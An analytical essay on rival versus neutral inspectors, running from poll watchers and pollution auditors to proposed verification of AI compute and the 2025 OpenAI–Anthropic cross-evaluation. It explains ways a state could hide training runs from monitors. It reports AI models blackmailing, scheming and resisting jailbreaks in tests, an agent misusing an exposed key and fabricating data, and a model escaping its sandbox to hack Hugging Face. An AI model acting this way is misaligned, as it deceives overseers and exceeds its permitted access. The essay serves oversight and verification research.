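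On this comparison, a party's observer raised its vote count by 1.5 per cent on average, and by up to 6 per cent for some parties. On average, a party that would have won 200 votes at a table without an observer won about 203 with one.

The 2015 working version, which covers 31,350 tables in Buenos Aires province and gives slightly different estimates, looks for the cause. In Argentina each party supplied its own ballot papers, and voters picked one in a closed classroom. Each party's observer had to replace its papers if they ran out or disappeared, so if a party's papers were stolen and it had no observer at the table, its supporters could not vote for it. Observers had no clear effect on turnout, which is evidence against ballot stuffing. But blank votes rose by about 3 per cent where the governing party had an observer, as would happen if that observer were removing other parties' papers.

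Whether the effect is a bias, as Casas and colleagues call it, depends on what the observers were doing. If they mostly prevented theft, the distorted counts were at the tables without observers. The best evidence that some observers did more than prevent theft is that one breakaway Peronist party gained about 2 per cent from having an observer at a table and nearly 7 per cent when that observer was the only one there. An observer who only guards against rivals should matter less when no rival is present. However, about a third of observers did not record their party, so some who seem to have been alone probably were not.

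The effect also disappeared in municipalities with more registered organ donors, which the working version uses as a measure of civic spirit. It recommends either equal numbers of partisan observers or only unbiased ones.

### When rivals watch the same count

Ascencio and Rueda (2019), in *Partisan Poll Watchers and Electoral Manipulation*, also found that parties did better where they had poll watchers, in this case in elections to Mexico's Chamber of Deputies. For each of two large parties, the difference was about 3 percentage points of the vote. They then modelled how parties deploy their watchers and found that parties send them where they expect their opponents to do the same. A party that mainly wanted to cheat would prefer places where nobody was watching, so Ascencio and Rueda conclude that the watchers' main role is protective. They add that the watchers are often involved in irregularities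 themselves.

Peru allows a clearer test because only two parties compete in a presidential runoff and the state prints a single ballot listing both. Pardo's *The Effect of Partisan Poll Watchers in Presidential Runoff Elections* compares 258,288 polling stations across the runoffs of 2011, 2016 and 2021, again using the alphabetical assignment of voters to stations within schools. When only one party had a watcher, the margin shifted towards that party by 0.31 percentage points if it went on to win the election and by 0.38 if it lost. When both had watchers, the margin was the same as at stations with none.

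The two watchers cancelled each other out, but with both present, spoiled votes also fell by 0.08 percentage points and the count took 3.4 per cent longer, or a little over a minute. Pardo's explanation is that each watcher argued for doubtful ballots marked for their own party, and that officials were more willing to accept a vote than to reject one. Nobody can check whether officials accepted the right ballots, because poll workers destroy them after the count.

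Pardo points out that a shift of 0.3 or 0.4 points is larger than the 0.2-point margin that decided the 2016 and 2021 elections, but a party would need to have the only watcher at most of the country's stations to gain much. In 2021 only 18 per cent of stations had a watcher from just one party. Applying Pardo's estimates to those stations gives the losing party a net gain of about 0.03 points, too little to have put the result in doubt.

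In Paraguay, party representatives count the votes themselves. Each voting table has three poll workers, and the law entitles the three largest parties to one each. Duarte and Carrizosa (2024), in *Getting a Seat at the (Electoral) Table*, examined about 21,000 tables in the 2018 general election. More than a third of the planned workers were replaced, and the two biggest parties, the Colorados and the Liberals, took most of the vacant seats.

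Two of the three workers at a table can settle a dispute, so it matters whether one party has a majority. At tables with two Colorados and one Liberal, the Colorado share was 0.51 points higher than at tables with one Colorado, one Liberal and one other worker. The Liberal share was 0.38 points lower, even though a Liberal was present. At tables with two Liberals and one Colorado, the Liberal share was 0.21 points higher and the Colorado share was not measurably lower.

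Small parties with no worker at the table lost votes in both cases, by 0.13 and 0.17 points. They lost more in the elections where they ran against both big parties than in those where many of them had allied with the Liberals. Two rivals may therefore protect themselves from each other while neglecting, or even cheating, everyone who is absent. States without nuclear weapons have a similar worry when they object to leaving verification to the nuclear powers.

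Having both rivals present may also make a result easier to believe. *Partisan Poll Watchers and Americans' Perceptions of Electoral Fairness* (Cohen and Sheagley, 2024) reports survey experiments that described invented elections with different kinds of watchers to national samples. Americans generally rated an election as fairer when both parties had watchers or when the watchers were state employees. This suggests that watchers from both parties can reassure the public, as neutral watchers can, though people may judge a real election differently once they know who won.

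The distortions in these studies are far smaller than the hypothetical 30 per cent rate at which Sudland's officers accused an innocent Norland. This is some evidence that open partisans can do honest work, but polling stations make honesty easier. Observers there argue over marks on paper that everyone in the room can see, so others can refute a wild claim at once. An officer who reports tyre tracks leading to a locked building has much more room to exaggerate. The INF rule that both sides sign every measurement on the spot made inspections more like a vote count.

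Polling stations also avoid the greatest weakness of rival inspection, that the host may keep the inspectors out. A party's observers have a legal right to be in the room, and ballot papers contain no military secrets. The election studies are therefore evidence about how partisans behave once they have access, but not about how much access a rival would get.

### Auditors whom the factory pays

An auditor who depends on the host for work has the opposite motive from a rival's inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons and report to the state regulator. The average fee was about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

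Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half under new rules, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not change it.
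- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the "back-checks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

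A 20 per cent chance of a back-check is a greater threat to an auditor who invents figures for several plants. If each plant's readings face that chance independently, an auditor who invents the figures for ten plants has an 89 per cent chance of a back-check on at least one of them.

To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants that still chose their own auditors, without telling the auditors. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The clearest sign of invention was the number of readings that fell just below the limit. For airborne particles, these were the shares between 75 and 100 per cent of it:

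| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to between 5 and 6 per cent. The table shows the gap that remained.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm with itself. They reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them. The Gujarat auditors changed their reports when only their incentives changed, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This matters for arms control because negotiators put so much effort into inspectors' nationality.

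About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new rules polluted less on average, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, because the regulator reserved these for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

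The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four rules, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule depends on the others. For example, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and back-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. They also have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy payments improved reporting in the second year.

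The Gujarat experiment shows what can happen when the host controls the inspector's income. The same problem arises when AI companies pay outside evaluators. Treaty inspectors rarely depend on the host for their pay, and no one has tested whether the rules used in Gujarat would make an international inspector less cautious or a rival less suspicious.

The back-check is the part most likely to carry over to arms control, because it compares a report with a second measurement and so can catch both false accusations and false reassurance. But while a second team can repeat a chimney reading ten days later, a mobile launcher may have moved by then, and a host that reluctantly admitted one team may refuse another. The plants also changed their behaviour under a regulator that could punish them, and a nuclear-armed state faces no such regulator.

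### Peer review at nuclear power plants

Nuclear plant operators have an inspection system in which hosts and inspectors come from the same industry. American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster.

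In a typical INPO evaluation, the institute's staff and specialists on loan from other operators spend about two weeks at a plant. They watch control room crews, follow maintenance jobs, interview workers and compare what they see with the industry's standards. WANO's reviews work similarly. Like ABACC's inspectors, the visitors do the same work in their regular jobs, and they can spot bad habits that the plant's staff no longer notice.

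INPO gives its findings to the company's managers and does not publish them. It reasons that workers will speak more freely about mistakes if their words cannot end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1992 an American appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold safety reports that INPO had given it in confidence. Companies still face some pressure to improve, because INPO also grades plants, and the grades can affect a company's standing among its peers and the cost of its insurance.

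The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its managers did not fix the problems. In 1987 the government regulator ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. INPO had no power to close the plant itself, and people living nearby could not read its warnings.

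American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in the early 1980s, and supporters of peer review give it some of the credit. Its share is hard to estimate because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every American nuclear operator also joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

Peer reviewers from other companies also want the host to run its reactor well, because a serious accident at one plant can bring stricter rules and public anger for all of them. Hostile states often lack such a motive, though Argentina and Brazil may have a similar interest in each other's nuclear reputation. Sudland's officers have no such reason to help Norland run its missile bases, and Sudland would not accept a treaty that required its officers to keep a violation confidential.

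## Rival inspectors and AI computing power

No government seems to have inspected a rival's AI data centres, so anyone choosing an inspector has to rely on proposals, a few laboratory tests and the record of older treaties. The proposals mostly concern compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the hours they are used. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and for the most advanced models it takes thousands of chips running for months. Inspectors can find a building full of chips more easily than a finished model, which is a set of computer files.

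### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips did the work their owner claims and that this work followed the rules. They must also confirm that there is no secret work on known chips and no large unreported cluster of chips.

A cheat would exploit the weakest check. Suppose inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of spotting a false record at a known data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre. A careful cheat would build a secret one, and better record-checking would not help inspectors find it.

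Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and need little preparation. The chips' security features have a mixed record, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers could add taps and sensors to current chips, but much of this equipment does not exist yet or has had little testing.

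### Counting and sealing the chips

Suppose two rival states, Norland and Sudland, each promise to announce any training run of more than 10 million chip-hours before it starts. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a similar bargain between the United States and China, which would give each side warning without capping what it can build. Norland declares a data centre with 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, and Sudland sends its own engineers to check. Norland's escorts stay with them throughout, as escorts did with inspectors at missile bases.

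The engineers compare the servers with Norland's list and open 30 at random. If Norland had moved a tenth of the chips to a secret site and left empty servers behind, the engineers would have a 96 per cent chance of opening at least one empty server. If it had moved 1 per cent, or 200 chips, the chance would be 26 per cent. But to collect 10,000 chips that way, Norland would have to take 200 from each of 50 such data centres, and Sudland would have a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty server if it inspected ten of those centres.

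The team then seals the servers and puts cameras at the exits, so chips cannot leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start doing this immediately, because it requires access to the building but no new technology.

Sudland now knows that the chips are where Norland said they were, but not what they are computing, because almost none of that is visible to a person standing beside them. The engineers have also seen how Norland connects its chips and how many are out of order. Daley worries that such details would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership of chips much less sensitive than their use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases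 were.

A neutral team could count chips as well as a rival team could. As at the missile base, Norland might show the neutral team more, but that team would be less likely to notice a dummy server or odd cabling.

### Reading the logs

Norland keeps a log of every job its chips run. Sudland wants to check that the log is true, but Norland will not share its research or its customers' data. A working draft called *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network cables and turning the passing data into hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. Sudland would receive only the hashes. Anyone who has the data can recompute its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. If Norland later changes a record, the record will no longer match its hash.

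Both sides have to trust the taps, so Baker and colleagues suggest using a simple, published design that they both examine, and taking apart a random sample of the devices. The Los Alamos researchers proposed much the same for warhead detectors.

The engineers can also check whether the log accounts for all the chips' time. In 30 days, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the log records 12.9 million chip-hours of work and 1 million of idleness and repairs. That leaves 500,000 unexplained. At that rate, one data centre would need 20 months to complete a secret training run above the limit, but 20 data centres working together could do it in one month. Scher and Thiergart expect it to become easier to spread a training run across many sites, so even a small gap at each site could matter.

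*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes detailed logs of this kind for AI companies, recording who ran each job, when and on which chips. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had good reasons to cheat. That may be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to check how a company divides its compute between serving customers and making its models more capable. The same error would be too large for Norland and Sudland, because 6 per cent of the compute at 20 such data centres is 17 million chip-hours a month.

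Sensors offer another check. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current flowing into a chip for 23.4 hours and trained a monitor to recognize permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of forbidden training hidden among permitted jobs, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 20,000 chips would set off about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for the many simultaneous alarms that a large training run should produce. The method also depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work, so someone Sudland trusts would have to watch Norland make it.

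Hashes reveal nothing useful about the data's contents, whoever holds them, so a neutral team would not protect Norland's data any better. The timing and size of the jobs are harder to hide, and over several months they could show how often Norland's researchers run experiments and when a new model is nearly ready. A neutral team could keep those patterns from Sudland.

Sudland's engineers would be better at judging whether the log makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars of compute on weather simulations. People who work in the AI industry would know at once that this was odd.

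### Re-running a sample on a guarded cluster

The hashes show that Norland has not altered its records, but its descriptions of its jobs could still be false. To test the descriptions, the engineers pick some jobs at random and run them again. If Norland had falsely described 5 per cent of its jobs, 60 re-runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Norland will not send its data to Sudland, but Sudland will not trust a result from Norland's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. Sudland supplies and runs the computers in an inner room. Norland controls the space around it, where its guards block radio signals, monitor the cables and search everyone who leaves. Norland brings in the data for the chosen jobs, Sudland's computers rerun those jobs, and only an agreed answer such as "match" or "no match" comes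 out. The computers' memory is then wiped.

Sixty such answers contain 60 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights of eight bits each contains 8 trillion bits, so Sudland would need more than 130 billion inspections to extract the weights through the answers. But a single answer could reveal a small secret, such as whether Norland trains its models on a particular kind of data, so Norland would want to approve the tests beforehand. Norland would also have to worry about bribed guards, though Baker and colleagues note that it already runs that risk in its own data centres.

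A neutral team would have the most difficulty replacing the rival at the trusted cluster. The arrangement works because each side guards against the other, and Sudland can rely on computers that it chose and protected. *A system overview* goes further and treats a chip as untrustworthy unless the side relying on it made it domestically. A neutral team would have to get its chips from a supplier that at least one side might distrust.

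Neutral experts could be more useful when a re-run fails to match. The cause might be cheating, a software mistake or a stray error in a chip's memory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that cheats will be harder to deter if they can pass off violations as faults, and that the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to a closer investigation, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. Somebody has to decide when to take the next step, and neither rival would want to leave that to the other.

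Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order". Small pilots have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo reports that it is building a re-running system on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

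### Looking for undeclared clusters

Sudland's engineers can search the declared data centre thoroughly and still learn little about what Norland has elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain for AI chips involves few companies. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to account for, since inspectors would have to reconstruct where they went.

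The people who build AI models may be the best source of information about a secret project, since any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They add that the number of contributors could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

A Norland engineer who speaks privately to a Sudland officer risks looking like a traitor, and Norland would suspect the officer of recruiting spies. Neutral interviewers would probably get more interviews and franker answers. But the tip that leads to an interview may have to come from Sudland's intelligence services. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national governments, according to Baker and colleagues.

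They also suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to check China and on China to check the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. That should work for violations that hurt the other side, but it would fail if both wanted to break the same rule and neither complained. Small parties in Paraguay had a similar problem when the two large parties counted the votes.

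### Who the proposals would send

Most of these plans cover equipment in much more detail than inspectors. Baker and colleagues state that they do not cover which organisations should do the checking. Two other proposals address treaty politics more directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, drafted an agreement to prevent the premature development of AI far beyond human ability. Its challenge inspections would take place within a coalition led by the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, compares verification through oversight, technical proof and the computing infrastructure itself.

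| Proposal | Who would check | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A government body or a third party; they leave the choice open | The INF Treaty or the IAEA |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | The IAEA |
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the two rivals | Challenge inspections for chemical weapons |
| *A system overview* | The rival state, with teams of varied backgrounds if the host insists | New START |
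| Daley | A technical staff that the two rivals govern jointly | Argentina and Brazil's ABACC |
| Dean and Larsen | A third-party auditor | The auditors in Gujarat |
| Shih and colleagues | Left to further research, testing and talks with governments and industry | British and Norwegian joint research |

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. The choice of inspector therefore matters more in the early years of an agreement, when people on site would do much of what devices might do later. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres and question them about their projects. A Sudland engineer who spent a year in a Norland laboratory would learn a great deal that Sudland's companies could use. A neutral engineer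 would learn just as much, and might later take a job with one of those companies.

In a coalition led by the United States and China, each would be the country most likely to request a challenge inspection of the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars inspectors from both the accusing and the accused country in such cases. If the coalition copied that rule, it would exclude many of the people who know advanced AI systems best. It could recruit engineers from allied countries instead, but the inspected country might not consider them neutral.

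Dean and Larsen's auditors would check companies' own reports, which might appear every two weeks. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a company should not choose its auditor or set the fee. Even a well-designed audit might not satisfy a rival state, because China would see an American auditor of American companies much as it would see the United States inspecting itself.

Shih and colleagues also discuss research that both countries could trust. Joint research can start before anyone has agreed on inspectors, and the test ban negotiations are a precedent. Daley describes an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 treaty's verification system. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which unofficial groups could begin.

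### Whether better assurance exposes more secrets

Daley builds on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and argues that it is self-reinforcing in AI. When a state limits access for fear of spying, opponents of the agreement use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the same data. A state also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might extract from records collected today.

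Daley's remedy, "filterability", is to separate the answer to the inspector's question from everything else and let the host check what inspectors collected and kept. He says it is still conjecture that this could work against a determined state.

Newer cryptography makes part of it look more feasible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software from the AI company Anthropic and its partners that can prove that a particular model wrote a particular reply. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, the idea physicists borrowed for checking warheads, so the weights stay secret. Producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing the reply. Proving every reply would be impractical, but if inspectors demanded proof for one reply in 10,000, chosen at random, the total computing needed would rise by less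 than 1 per cent.

FlashProve covers only the replies of a finished model. It does not show how the model was trained or what other chips were doing at the time. Anthropic's team also does not promise that its written design, the version with formal proofs and the working code agree in every detail.

These methods answer Daley's concern best for model weights and algorithms, the secrets that matter most to AI companies, because Sudland could check a good deal about Norland's computing jobs without seeing either. The methods do less to hide when the chips are busy, and Sudland could combine that information with satellite pictures and job advertisements. But Sudland could learn some of this without a treaty, since data centres are large and use a lot of power, so the harm from inspection should be measured by how much it adds to what Sudland could already learn.

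No cryptographic proof can settle how much uncertainty a government should accept. On that question, the record is more encouraging than Daley's account suggests. American and Soviet negotiators escaped a similar spiral by accepting coarse X-rays of missile canisters. But missile designs changed slowly, so the same reading stayed useful for years, while an agreed test for AI training might be out of date within months.

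### Where the nuclear precedents fail

INF inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile and know that it was gone. Inspectors can't confirm the destruction of an AI model this way, because the owner may have kept a copy. They therefore need to catch a forbidden training run before it ends. Norland's 20,000 chips could finish a run of 10 million chip-hours in three weeks, so a team that came once a month might arrive after the model had been trained and copied. Daley says that detection at that point provides information, not a warning. The permanent teams at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna are therefore a better precedent for monitoring AI training than the short visits to missile bases.

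The limit would also become less effective over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a run below 10 million chip-hours might eventually produce a model that the agreement was meant to cover. Some models also become more capable, without any new training, when they are given more computing time for each answer. Baker and colleagues think that rules based on compute can help monitor the most advanced models only for a time, while other countries prepare defences.

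Private companies own many of the sites. The Soviet team at Magna also watched a private company's plant, but a data centre may hold the data of thousands of customers, and a company's secrets could be very valuable to firms in the inspectors' own country. A government can order a company to admit inspectors, but if the company cheats, the other side still has to decide whether the government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and data centre owners to report violations they discover, so that their silence would count against them.

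NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, raises a more basic objection. It argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability, and the real competition is over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason not to treat AI models like warheads, but a weaker reason not to inspect chips, which are an input that people can count. However, the same chips serve hospitals, shops and armies, so a cap on them would harm a country far more than a cap on missiles, and inspectors would have to look at much more that is outside their remit.

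### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI safety, but nothing nearly as ambitious as inspection. Their talks grew out of President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo.

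David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, rejected the idea in September. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Around the same time, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called for more dialogue on AI.

Sacks is right that the more sophisticated tools are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would be needed to let the data centres reopen. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a known data centre is switched off, but confirming that a running one is doing only permitted work is much harder.

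On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China had not said whether it would accept (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Such a channel relies on each country to report its own accidents, so it involves no inspectors.

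Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Inspectors would struggle to check that promise, because the same software can run with or without a person approving its decisions. Trump also said both leaders want AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

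That same week, the US government tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in other countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could relax such bans if it could verify how buyers used the chips, which would give China a reason to admit inspectors. But Stanciuc reports that the September talks did not cover export controls.

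## Rival developers and AI test results

Inspectors can learn how much computing a company has done by counting chips and reading logs, but someone has to test the finished model to learn whether it deceives its users or helps them build a weapon. AI companies do most of this testing themselves. A competitor has the skill to check their results and a commercial reason to look for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have published one round of tests of each other's models.

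### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported results for its own models. They exchanged findings before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, and both published on 27 August.

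The testers used an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that they would not interfere with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not the ChatGPT or Claude products. Access was not quite equal. OpenAI's report quotes the reasoning Claude wrote out before answering, while Anthropic could not use tests that depended on a model's private reasoning.

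Anthropic relied mostly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The auditor started from 250 short instructions, played the users and invented situations. The main scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model scored the conversations and could not see which model was being tested unless that model named itself.

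OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as asking how people committed a crime "in the past". They also covered scheming, which here meant lying, cheating on a task or deliberately underperforming.

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping simulated users do serious harm | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing; o3 and Sonnet 4 were cautious |
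| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests in extreme scenarios | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in an invented scenario, in a version modified for these two models | 9% for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks, with 60 questions in about 20 variations each | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker |
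| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far less but made more errors |
| OpenAI | Scheming in 13 staged situations, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; the two companies' models barely differed |

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic's scores depended heavily on which 250 instructions its researchers had written, and both sets of tests put models in artificial situations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

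### Was each company harder on its rival?

Each report credits the other company's models with strengths, and neither looks like an attack. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models, meaning at least as close to behaving as a developer would want. OpenAI found Claude the best at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. When OpenAI's automatic grader gave Claude a lower score on one set of jailbreaks, OpenAI's staff read the transcripts instead of letting the score stand, and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes.

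A smaller bias would be hard to detect, because each company had built its tests around its own models. Anthropic ran many of its tests through text-only software designed for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts. But Anthropic had written its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind, which could make Claude look worse. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models. A tie on those tests could mean that Claude is more prone to scheming, or only that the scenarios work on any model.

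The two sets of tests overlap most on misuse. Both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easy to misuse and o3 much harder. They disagreed about o4-mini. OpenAI rated it above Claude for resisting jailbreaks, while Anthropic listed it among the models that were worse on many counts, including misuse. Each company's result favored its own models, as a biased tester's would, but unbiased testers could also have reached these results because the methods differed. OpenAI's jailbreak test used disguised requests, while Anthropic's auditor held long conversations and could give the model instructions that encouraged harm.

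To measure bias, both companies would have to run the same tests on the same models and grade the answers separately. Suppose Anthropic found that OpenAI's models failed 10 percentage points more often than Claude, and OpenAI found that its own models failed 2 points less often. If both companies were equally biased towards their own models, the true difference would be 4 points, and each company's bias would have shifted its result by 6. But the biases might not be equal, so a neutral tester would need to run at least some of the same tests.

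Simultaneous publication may also have affected the results, because each company knew that its rival was about to report on its models. This would discourage unfair accusations, but it might also discourage harsh ones that were accurate.

### The agreement that stalled

Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they took a lot of organising and required experience with unfamiliar models. The two companies nevertheless discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks on 21 September 2026. The companies and their lawyers had held them earlier that year, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept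 the other's data.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as ongoing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons, but the source was a podcast's summary of other reporting. No signed agreement has become public, so the deal has probably lapsed.

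Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, had proposed a much wider scheme on 14 September. Under his plan, the main American developers and "three or four" leading Chinese companies would test each other's models, according to Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. Musk argued that competitors would at least raise the alarm, whereas a company that tests its own model is judging its own work.

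The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. This is a serious gap because companies use their newest models internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. Testers with API access also cannot see how a company trains a model. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent in training used an exposed key to try to fetch historical data and made the data up when that failed. Anthropic's testers could not have seen this from outside. They also could not have watched the secure test environment from which an OpenAI model escaped in the summer of 2026 before hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

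The rule against keeping data was meant to stop a competitor from using a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. But if the rule covered transcripts of the tests, a tester who found something alarming would have to delete the evidence. The companies could avoid this by leaving the transcripts with the host and both signing a hash of them, much as American and Soviet inspectors both signed their measurements.

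### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outsiders much deeper access. Embedded evaluators would get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures, according to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* They could publish their main findings, including what access the company had refused, free of its editorial control. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the plan within hours. Later that month Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but the two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

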